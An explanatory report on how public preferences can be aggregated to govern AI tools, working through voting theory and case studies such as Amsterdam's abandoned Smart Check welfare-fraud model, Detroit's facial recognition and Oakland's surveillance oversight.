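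In this example, a large enough audit would be a better way to resolve the dilemma, because whether the tool exceeds 5 per cent is a question of fact. If the audit shows that it does, the second resident will support suspension and the proposal will pass by two votes to one. If the audit shows that it doesn't, all three will want to keep the tool.

Condorcet showed that a majority vote can settle a factual question well if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. If 13 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right about 77 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 23 per cent if each has only a 40 per cent chance. Residents who have never seen a tool's error records and have all heard the same speakers are unlikely to meet these conditions, so it makes more sense to ask them what error rate they would accept than what the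 error rate is.

### What a supermajority protects

A theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952 strongly supports simple majority voting between two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, majority rule is the only method that works for any set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to changed votes in the right direction. If one option needs a supermajority to win, the method no longer treats the options alike, because the other option is the default and can survive even if most people oppose it.

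With an 80 per cent threshold, 11 of the 13 residents would have to support a change. No more than nine agree on any comparison, so the county would keep H, R or A, whichever it already had. A two-thirds threshold requires nine votes. The county could then move from A to R and from R to H, but not from H to A, which only eight residents support. This breaks the cycle in favour of H.

It can be right to favour a default. Criminal juries presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and a county might likewise demand overwhelming support before it lets a machine refuse benefits. But requiring overwhelming support for safeguards favours whatever the county does now. Snohomish's 80 per cent rule defeated a proposal to protect jobs that had 79 per cent support. If the rule had instead required 80 per cent support to replace a department, the proposal's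 supporters could have blocked the replacement.

### Grades and medians

Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, which, unlike grades, contain no information about how good or bad people think an option is. Suppose the five residents who rank H first call it excellent, R good and A poor. The other two groups call their first choice excellent, their second acceptable and their last poor. An option's median grade is the seventh of its 13 grades, ordered from best to worst. The median is "good" for R and "acceptable" for H and A, so R wins. Dropping A from the list would not change the grades of the other two.

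The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that median grades meet versions of all five of Arrow's conditions when the number of voters is odd. But people have to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If some grade much more harshly than others, a result similar to Arrow's applies. The median can also override a minority with strong views. R could have a median grade of "good" even if six of the 13 residents called it intolerable.

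*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends medians for setting numerical thresholds because they limit the influence of outliers and of people who exaggerate. If seven residents want an error limit of 5 per cent and six want 15, the average is 9.6 per cent, which nobody asked for. One of the six could raise the average to 16.2 by demanding a limit of 100 per cent. The median is 5 in both cases, so it protects against exaggeration but doesn't reflect the six residents' preference at all.

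### Deliberation that narrows the options

Discussion can remove a cycle without making everyone agree. The three rules fall naturally on a scale of how much the machine does, from H through R to A. Nine of the residents have rankings that fit this scale, because they have one favourite and like rules less the further they are from it in either direction. The rankings of the four who put A first do not fit, because they put R, the middle rule, last.

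Their reason was that officials would approve recommendations unread. If county records showed officials regularly overruling the machine, three of the four might move R above H. R would then beat H by 7 to 6 and A by 9 to 4, ending the cycle. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that one option always beats every other when the number of voters is odd and every ranking fits the same scale. The winner is the favourite of the middle voter, here the seventh from either end. Most residents would still have a different favourite, but no majority would prefer another option to R.

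The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes has this effect. A facilitator can also produce it by suggesting the scale. If the question is "how much should the machine do?", a resident who cares mainly about which rule gets claimants their money fastest may end up with a ranking that fits the scale but leaves out that concern. This method overrides people who have a good reason to see the options differently, and the final vote may not show that they disagreed.

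### Giving each group its share

Majority voting can override the same people every time. Proportional rules aim to prevent this by giving a group that makes up 40 per cent of residents, for example, about 40 per cent of the influence over a series of decisions. Baharav and colleagues studied whether a fixed scoring formula that gives each feature a weight can produce proportional influence.

A program could decide which refused claims an official should review first. If 60 per cent of residents want the largest claims first and 40 per cent want the smallest first, the usual method is to average the weights they give to claim size. Because the two groups' weights are exact opposites, the average favours large claims, and the program puts them first every time, just as it would if the minority had not taken part.

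Baharav and colleagues propose averaging directions instead. One can draw each group's weights as an arrow, with claim size along one axis and another feature, such as waiting time, along the other. Here the two arrows point in opposite directions, 180 degrees apart. The "angular mean" is the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows. If x is its angle from the majority's arrow, the program has to minimise:

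0.6 × x² + 0.4 × (180 − x)²

The new formula is 72 degrees from the majority's. If claims are spread evenly in all directions, a formula agrees with a group on a share of pairs equal to 1 − (angle ÷ 180), so the new formula ranks two claims as the majority does in 60 per cent of pairs and as the minority does in 40 per cent. Baharav and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, the angular mean gives each group at least its share over the long run. The result also held in their tests with other spreads.

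The method can also satisfy both groups' entitlements in an odd way. In the example, the formula gives claim size a weight of 0.31 and waiting time a weight of 0.95, so it orders claims mostly by waiting time, which neither group mentioned.

The guarantee is also weak for small groups. A group that makes up 10 per cent of residents is entitled to agreement on 10 per cent of pairs, but a random order would agree with it on half. In one test, Baharav and colleagues used 404 people's judgements about who should receive a kidney, considering only the two features on which those people differed most. The angular mean gave the worst-treated person 3.3 times their entitlement of 1 in 404, which is still agreement on less than 1 per cent of pairs.

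A more flexible method called Proportional Sequential Borda reached about 19 per cent for the worst-treated person in the same test. It puts the option with the most Borda points at the top, reduces the weight of the people who helped it win, and repeats the process for the next place. It can guarantee shares, rounded down, within each batch of cases, which no fixed formula can do. But a claim's place depends on which other claims arrive with it, so the county cannot publish the weights in advance.

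Money is easier to divide than a place in a queue. The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter the same virtual budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it between them. Suppose the 13 residents have $520,000 for safeguards, or $40,000 each. Eight of them want an appeals office for $200,000 and better data for $250,000. The other five want an official to read disputed refusals, for $180,000. If the county funds the most popular projects first, the eight get both of theirs and too little is left for the official. With equal shares, the eight have $320,000, which covers the appeals office but not the data as well, and the five have $200,000, which covers the official. The remaining $140,000 goes unspent unless the county adds a rule for using it.

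### Komitee Equal Shares in Winterthur

*Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes a version of this method that residents of a Swiss city used to fund cultural projects. A foundation invited people drawn by lot from the city's register, and 38 of them formed the committee. They agreed on eight aims, such as curiosity and learning, and each member distributed points among them to set their weights. They also voted on what share of the money should be allocated by individual votes rather than by the aims. Answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, with a median of 50, so they split the money equally between the two.

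On the decision day in March 2025, small groups discussed how well projects served each aim and awarded points, and then members awarded points individually. The program divided half the money among the members, giving each a virtual budget of roughly 5,000 Swiss francs, and the other half among the aims, from 19 per cent for curiosity and learning to 6 per cent for tradition and history. It funded 43 of 121 proposals for 378,901 francs. Receipts showed who had "paid" for each one. A travelling puppet theatre, for example, needed the points from both 17 individual members and the groups to be funded.

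The method guarantees that nobody spends more than their budget and that supporters cover the full cost of every funded project. Because the aims have unequal budgets, Yang and Scheurer leave open whether the method is still proportional in the strict sense. The aim "tradition and history" had a budget of about 11,400 francs, while applicants could request up to 40,000 per project, so a project that cost more than this budget and served only this aim also needed individual supporters.

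Yang and Scheurer calculated that funding the most popular projects first would have supported 35 projects using individual votes alone, or 33 using the groups' points alone. Because this comparison changes both the voting method and the kind of vote, it doesn't show how much equal shares contributed. Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or fairly satisfied with their part in the selection. Several had not understood the calculation. One said it was good to know that "somehow everything was taken into account", which suggests that not everyone understood the process from the receipts, though the day's schedule left little time to study them.

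A county could use the method to choose a package of safeguards, but not to choose between H, R and A for a single claim, because a claim can have only one final decision-maker.

### Agreement across opinion groups

In Polis, an online discussion tool, participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They cannot reply to one another. The program groups people who vote alike and then looks for statements with support in every group.

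One way to score a statement is to multiply the groups' levels of agreement. Suppose one group has 800 members and another has 200. A statement with 90 per cent support in the large group and 20 per cent in the small one has 76 per cent support overall but scores only 0.18. A statement with 70 per cent support in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks higher, although fewer people agree with it. A large group therefore cannot push a statement to the top if the small group strongly opposes it, but people too few to form their own group do not have this protection.

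Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis in 2023 for Collective Constitutional AI. A "constitution" here is a written list of principles that developers train a chatbot to follow. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and judged principles. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the rest slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles when training a model it released.

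Ovadya and colleagues rank such exercises from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, a company or government decides alone. At level 1 the public informs the decision, at level 2 its proposals take effect unless the authority vetoes them by a set procedure, at level 3 they are binding, and at level 5 the public also controls when and how to hold a vote. By these definitions, Collective Constitutional AI was at level 1, because Anthropic decided what to do with the results. Bachmann and colleagues add that its procedure offers no formal guarantees and does not use established results in social choice theory.

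Looking for common ground can also miss what people disagree about. All 13 residents might agree that a person must be able to change the outcome of a claim. That is worth knowing, but H, R and A all allow it, so it would not help the county choose among them.

### Leaving the disagreement in the record

An agency can also decline to combine the answers. Montréal's proposed value register would do this for contested criteria by publishing each group's ratings separately. Bachmann and colleagues describe a similar option for training data, called soft labels. Developers record that 60 per cent of readers thought a refusal letter was respectful and 40 per cent did not, rather than labelling it "respectful" because most readers thought so. This keeps the minority's view in the data, and in several settings it has improved a model's predictions.

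Recording residents' views without combining them does not settle whether to send the letter. If residents have not agreed on a rule, the official or the developer has to decide, and that decision can override everyone who took part, even though all their views were recorded accurately.

In *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024) compare voting with having developers sort through people's comments. Sorting allows more detailed answers, but developers may drop some of them without anyone noticing. Voting gives a clear result, but whoever runs the project writes the options and decides how much each vote counts. Counting all votes equally is also a decision, which an agency should be able to defend if some voters are claimants and others will never encounter the system. An agency that leaves a question open should at least name the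 person who will settle it in practice and require that person to give written reasons.

### One standard, local standards or a floor

So far, all 13 residents have had to share one rule. Now suppose the five who favour H live in one district and each group of four lives in its own. If each district sets its own standard, everyone gets their first choice, while a single standard gives at most five people theirs. This is the main argument for local standards, and it is strongest when one district's choice has little effect on the others. The county could also compare the districts' results to learn which rule works best.

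The argument for a single standard is equal treatment. Without one, an official could decide one person's claim while a machine decides the claim of someone across the street with the same income and rent. Some systems also affect people who have no vote in the district, such as drivers from elsewhere whom a licence plate camera records. Uniform rules are also easier to audit, because the county needs one large sample of claims instead of three.

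Real districts are also less tidy than these. If a tenth of residents claim benefits and are spread evenly across the county, the other nine-tenths can outvote them in every district. Local standards help a minority only when it is concentrated in one place.

A rights floor, a minimum that every district must meet and may exceed, would help a scattered minority. The county could guarantee that anyone whose claim is refused can request a review by a person with the power to change the result. H, R and A can all meet this condition, so each district could keep its favourite, but none could abolish reviews to save money.

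The economist Amartya Sen proved that such protections can conflict with what everyone wants. If at least two people each have a personal matter on which their own preference must prevail, no rule that accepts every set of preferences can also respect every unanimous preference. A county that adopts a floor will therefore sometimes stop people from getting what they all say they want. It also needs someone other than the district's voters, such as a legislature or a court, to set the floor, because a majority that could set it could also lower it.

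For benefit claims, a minimum standard with local choice above it seems best, because a wrong refusal can make someone lose their home and claimants are a minority nearly everywhere. A single standard is more practical for cameras that follow cars across district lines. Bachmann and colleagues recommend deciding separately on each use of an AI system because people's preferences may differ between uses. By the same reasoning, a county could decide separately for each tool whether to allow local standards.

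### Testing whether a system responds to people

Most of this theory concerns a single vote, but a developer makes many decisions before a system is ready. Bachmann and colleagues list decisions the public could help make: whether to build the system at all, what data to use, how to label the data, what type of model and goals to choose, what principles to train the system on, whether it is good enough to introduce, and which sources it may consult in use. They match many of these to known voting problems. For example, choosing a constitution is like electing a committee, with principles as the candidates, so existing methods for representing minorities on committees could apply.

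They also treat the finished system as a voting rule that takes in a request and the stated preferences of various groups, and returns an answer. Conditions like Arrow's can then be turned into tests, including the condition that nobody should be worse off for having taken part. A tester could run a benefits chatbot on 1,000 questions with and without the preferences submitted by a claimants' group, ask the group which answers it prefers, and count how often its own input made things worse. Another test compares the system's answers with those it gives when it ignores everyone's preferences. If all the groups prefer the answers that ignore their preferences, the consultation has done harm.

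Equal treatment alone does not show that anyone has influence, because a system that ignores everybody also treats them all alike. Bachmann and colleagues therefore suggest checking over time whether a group that makes up a given share of the people concerned influences at least that share of decisions. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave open who should count as a stakeholder and how much weight each should have.

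Methods exist for choosing a small set of measures that represents different groups fairly, and medians work for choosing a threshold once the measure is fixed. Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on choosing both together with a guarantee of fairness. This gap matters for any design benchmark because the two choices depend on each other. In the audit of 100 benefit claims, for example, the definition of an error determined whether the program met the limit.

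## What the records of deployed systems show

An agency can carefully choose its measure, threshold and voting rule and then ignore the result. Finding out whether people's stated expectations change systems requires comparing what they asked for with what an agency later built, bought or switched off. Few projects publish enough to make this comparison, so the evidence comes mainly from surveys of participatory projects and a handful of well-documented cases.

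### How much people get to decide

For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues read 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Most of the projects only consulted people. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, for example how the system explains its results. Eight let them influence the model, such as the information it uses or the score at which it flags somebody. Eight projects, not necessarily the same ones, involved people in shaping the system's purpose.

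Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 asked only once. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and three projects kept community members involved from beginning to end.

No project let participants reject AI as a solution. This was almost inevitable, because Delgado and colleagues only included papers that described the design of an AI system, and a project that dropped AI at the first meeting would have had no design to describe. The interviews are better evidence. Interviewees reported that they could often discuss only how to deploy AI, not whether to deploy it. They blamed deadlines, funding and company targets, and one who worked in the public sector noted that children have no legal power to decide anything.

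*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer survey, gives a more encouraging picture. It presents an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, nearly all begun since 2018. The table shows the stages at which people took part, and a project can count at more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
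| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Mushkani classes 39 projects as community-led and only six as public consultation. The atlas leaves out projects that document no way for people to influence decisions, so these counts don't contradict Delgado and colleagues. Mushkani also warns that the atlas is not a census. The searches were mainly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America and Europe. A complaints channel in a public register of algorithms can count as participation in governance, even if no complaint has changed a system.

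The surveys consistently show that people rarely influence how developers build and train a model. At this stage, developers choose the algorithm and also decide what counts as an error and how high a score triggers an investigation. They may reasonably think that residents have little to add on the choice of algorithm, but that is a weaker reason for leaving residents out of the other two decisions.

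### What agencies write down

Pandey and Saxena blame part of the problem on record-keeping. An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it records what it has categories for, such as meetings held, attendance and comments by topic. It sets these categories before anybody speaks. A request to move a police camera fits one of them, but an objection to having any cameras may not, so it drops out of the record and the agency never has to answer it. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's account of how states simplify what they govern. If they are right, better workshops will not help, because the categories will stay the same.

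They looked for this pattern in 22 documents: eight on Allegheny County's child welfare tool, seven on facial recognition in Detroit and seven on surveillance technology in Oakland. They coded each document in five categories. The table shows how these categories apply to a passage in which Allegheny County calls community engagement "a priority" and mentions six meetings about the project.

| Category | What the coder looks for | Result for the passage |
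|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Whether residents appear in quotation, in paraphrase, as a number or not at all | No resident appears, and the county is the one acting. |
| Input language | The words for what residents contributed, such as "feedback" or "refusal" | The words describe the county's process, not residents' views. |
| Decision language | The reasons for the agency's decision | The passage gives none. |
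| Structural position | Where in the document residents' views appear | Engagement has a prominent place. |
| Absence markers | What residents said elsewhere that the document leaves out | The passage omits what people said at the meetings. |

According to a 2018 evaluation, the outside stakeholders Allegheny County consulted were mostly agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the eight documents lists families as participants. Service providers may know families well, but they do not risk losing a child. At the meetings, presenters explained that the tool used only data the county already owned. That explanation addressed concerns about data collection, but not parents' objection that claiming benefits counted against them.

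However, families may have been at the meetings even though they are absent from the documents. The evidence that the county filtered out the objection about poverty is also thin. Pandey and Saxena say they included one document by a community group for each case, but their list has none for Allegheny. They take the objection from Brown and colleagues' workshops, whose results appeared in 2019, three years after the tool launched. Those workshops show what the county could have learned by asking families, but they don't show that families had already raised the objection with officials, who then left it out.

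Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval, and connected it to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses. Opponents put their objections on the record at several council hearings. On 29 September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the technology was racially biased and that mostly white cities were banning it while Detroit used it on Black residents. Councilmember James Tate replied, in effect, that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract.

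Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned a statement about racism into one preference among others, which it could then outweigh. This describes the exchange fairly but is not good evidence of filtering. Their summary lists "opposition to contract renewal" as documented and the demand for non-deployment as filtered out, although the two are nearly the same. Their source for the hearing is a report by the radio station WDET, not the council's minutes. The council seems to have understood what opponents wanted and voted against it, so a better form for recording testimony would not have changed the outcome.

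A 2021 Detroit ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. It has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define and the council approves in closed session. Petty predicted that officials could use repeated extensions to get around the rule. Police face real emergencies, but a council could limit the exception by defining an emergency itself and letting each approval expire after a fixed period.

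Oakland gives residents more power than Allegheny County, because the city cannot lawfully buy surveillance technology without consultation, which Allegheny could simply mention afterwards. Oakland created a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after a campaign against a surveillance centre at the port. Under the city's surveillance ordinance, the council may approve a technology only after it has considered the commission's recommendation and found that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. The police must also report every year on their use of the technology.

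A right to review purchases is of little use if the buyer can withhold the documents. The commission consists of nine volunteers and had no full-time staff to collect information from city departments. In 2021 the advocacy group Secure Justice sued, alleging that the police and the city attorney had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had asked for. Pandey and Saxena also describe this as the commission chair's lawsuit.

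Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions: a power to refuse that existed before any particular consultation, a body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reports. All four are plausible, but all were present in one city, so the comparison cannot show which of them matter. Oakland also had experienced campaigners and legal expertise. The power to refuse belongs to the city council, which must consider the commission's advice but can reject it.

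The three cases cannot show how common the trap is, because Pandey and Saxena chose them for their differences. They defend this as the right way to find out whether a mechanism operates under different conditions. A bigger limitation is that documents reveal how officials described a decision, not what persuaded them. Even for Oakland, the study does not report whether the commission's advice ever stopped or changed a purchase. The coding is also least certain at the boundary between input language and absence, where the argument depends on it most. The two researchers' disagreements were mainly about this boundary, and they settled them by discussion.

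### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam has published much more about a model it abandoned. Smart Check was meant to select the welfare applications that needed investigation, which caseworkers had been doing themselves. Investigators can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home. More than half of the investigations found nothing wrong, and the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from its start in 2019.

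Amsterdam chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to particular facts about an applicant, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 facts, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also tested the results for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first version that show how much a judgment of bias depends on the measure used.

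| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

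The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure as mainly about efficiency. The choice was reasonable and clearly linked to harm, but the people who would be investigated did not make it.

Benefit recipients were represented on the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that also included advocates and others. City employees presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings with it. In response to members' comments, the city used fewer facts about applicants and dropped some that could cause bias, such as age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It also called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

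The city went ahead after its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported it and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. But the council's argument about proportion was not emotional, and testing the model for bias could not resolve it, because even a perfectly fair model would score many honest people to find a few dishonest ones.

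In the first tests, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city corrected this by reweighting the training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave Western cases more weight and non-Western cases less, and it did the opposite among those who had not. The model then wrongly flagged the two groups at almost equal rates. However, the gap between them in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not been checking.

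The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias reversed, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people for investigation than before and was hardly better at choosing them. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for investigation was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent. A higher threshold would have reduced wrong flags, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias reversed.

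In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. Groot Wassink later said that an algorithm with so much bias would have been very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have objected. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council had asked the city to stop on principle, but when the city did stop 20 months later, it was because the model had failed a test. If the model had passed, the city would probably have kept it despite the council's objection. The council may still have had some indirect influence, since its opposition made public criticism more likely.

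After stopping the pilot, the city still relied on its caseworkers, and its tests found that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system discriminated and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on the cost of living, the paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. If the city had followed the council's advice in 2022, it would have saved the cost of the pilot, but it might also have dropped its study of caseworkers' bias. A promised report on that bias has been postponed several times.

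Amsterdam's public records support Pandey and Saxena's claim better than the Detroit case does. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists the model as "out of use". Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists as advantages that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally. It mentions neither the pilot's results nor the Participation Council's objection. In Open Research Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city credits the council with "valuable input" and notes that the algorithm was discontinued, but not that the council had asked for this. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* presents the project as an example of involving citizens.

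A civil servant who consulted these pages would learn that claimants had helped to design Smart Check, but not that they had wanted to end it. The officials in charge at the time knew about the objection, so the omission affects what other agencies can learn from the case more than it explains why the city went ahead.

### Participation-washing

Critics call it participation-washing when an organisation uses consultation to make a project look legitimate without giving people any real influence. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane et al., 2020) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples. Participation is work when a company trains a model on people's data without consent or pay. A single focus group about users' preferences is consultation. Participation as justice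 requires a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which the community helps decide whether to build the model.

Birhane and colleagues point to a much older case, in which British colonial administrators in 1920s Africa governed through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' involvement, although local people had to obey colonial rules. They also argue that a consultation run by a company cannot replace democratic law-making. Workshop participants have only the influence that the organiser allows them, without the right that citizens have to hold a legislature to account.

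The usual defence is that some participation is better than none. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours but thought that getting closer to what people need was still a win. Smart Check gives this some support, because the Participation Council persuaded the city to remove age from the model. Birhane and colleagues, who want more participation in AI, add that some benefits, such as the knowledge people gain and the contacts they make, are gradual and hard to measure. Counting only changes to the software will miss these benefits.

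The defence works if the agency would have built the same system without consulting anyone, but not if the consultation helps a bad project win approval it would otherwise have been denied. That does not seem to have happened in Amsterdam, since the members put their opposition in writing and stopped attending. Leaving made it harder for the city to claim their support at the time, but they also gave up any chance of influencing the choice of fairness measure or the score that triggered an investigation.

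Refusal is more powerful when the organiser needs something that participants own. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition. They refused to share the recordings with companies because they wanted Māori people to build and benefit from any resulting tools. Benefit claimants rarely have this leverage, because the agency already holds their records.

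### Conditions for influence

The cases suggest which conditions help, though four cases cannot prove that any of them is necessary.

| System | When affected people or their advocates had a say | Who could stop it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny's screening tool | No record of families taking part before the launch | The county | It launched in 2016. |
| Detroit's facial recognition | At hearings up to 2020, three years after the first contract | The city council | The council extended the contract, then passed a law on new technology. |
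| Oakland's surveillance technology | Before the city council votes | The city council | The council must consider the advice, but the commission struggled to get documents. |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | From autumn 2021, two years into the work | The city's executive | The city removed some data, then stopped after a failed pilot. |

Early input helps because an agency that has already signed a contract or spent years on a model has more to lose by stopping, but it is not enough on its own. The Participation Council objected before the first test results came in, and the city continued for 20 months anyway.

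Someone also needs the power to stop the system and a reason to use that power. Amsterdam's staff knew that the project would be cancelled if they could not correct the bias, and they judged the live pilot on whether the model was unbiased and better than caseworkers. This comes close to a design benchmark because it had measures and a consequence. However, no published limit specified how much bias was too much, so the decision depended on an official's judgement. Several people on the project wanted another 12 months of testing instead of cancellation. A city could avoid that argument by letting claimants help set the limit and publishing it before the pilot begins.

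Oakland's experience shows that a volunteer commission needs staff. Its nine members cannot check the police department's use of technology if they must chase every document themselves. The city could pay for an analyst for the commission, and refuse to consider a purchase until the commission has the documents it requested.

A duty to reply would require little of agencies. Pandey and Saxena argue that years of testimony without a proper answer harm people's ability to keep taking part in politics, and they quote Petty as being "beyond exhausted". One person's words cannot establish a general effect, but they suggest why fewer people may come to an agency's next meeting. Amsterdam's own guidelines tell officials to explain their choices "honestly and clearly". The city could do this for Smart Check by publishing the Participation Council's letter and its own reply in the register. The Snohomish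 assembly has not received such a public explanation either.

### What the law requires

The strongest duties to consult in these cases come from the surveillance laws in Oakland and Detroit. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had a law of this kind. These laws cover surveillance technology, so they might not apply to a program that screens benefit claims.

European data protection law covers more systems but requires less. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must assess the impact of high-risk data processing in advance and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. The organisation initially decides when consultation is appropriate, and it does not have to follow the views it receives.

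Other rules require disclosure or testing that residents can use, but do not give them a say. Lighthouse Reports mentions the EU's AI Act, which provides for the registration of high-risk systems, and a New York City rule that has required bias audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023. An employer can comply with an audit rule without asking applicants what kind of bias matters.

Dutch welfare law is more specific. Article 47 of the Participation Act requires each municipality to make rules for involving claimants or their representatives, including a chance to give early advice, but lets the municipality decide what form this takes. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) records that the city council repealed the ordinance behind the Participation Council. The city's executive had proposed the repeal on 12 December 2023, within weeks of ending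 the Smart Check pilot. There is no evidence that the two decisions were connected. The city now has an Advisory Council, whose appointment rules appear to bar former members of the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). If so, the people who had objected to Smart Check could not bring that experience to the new body as members.
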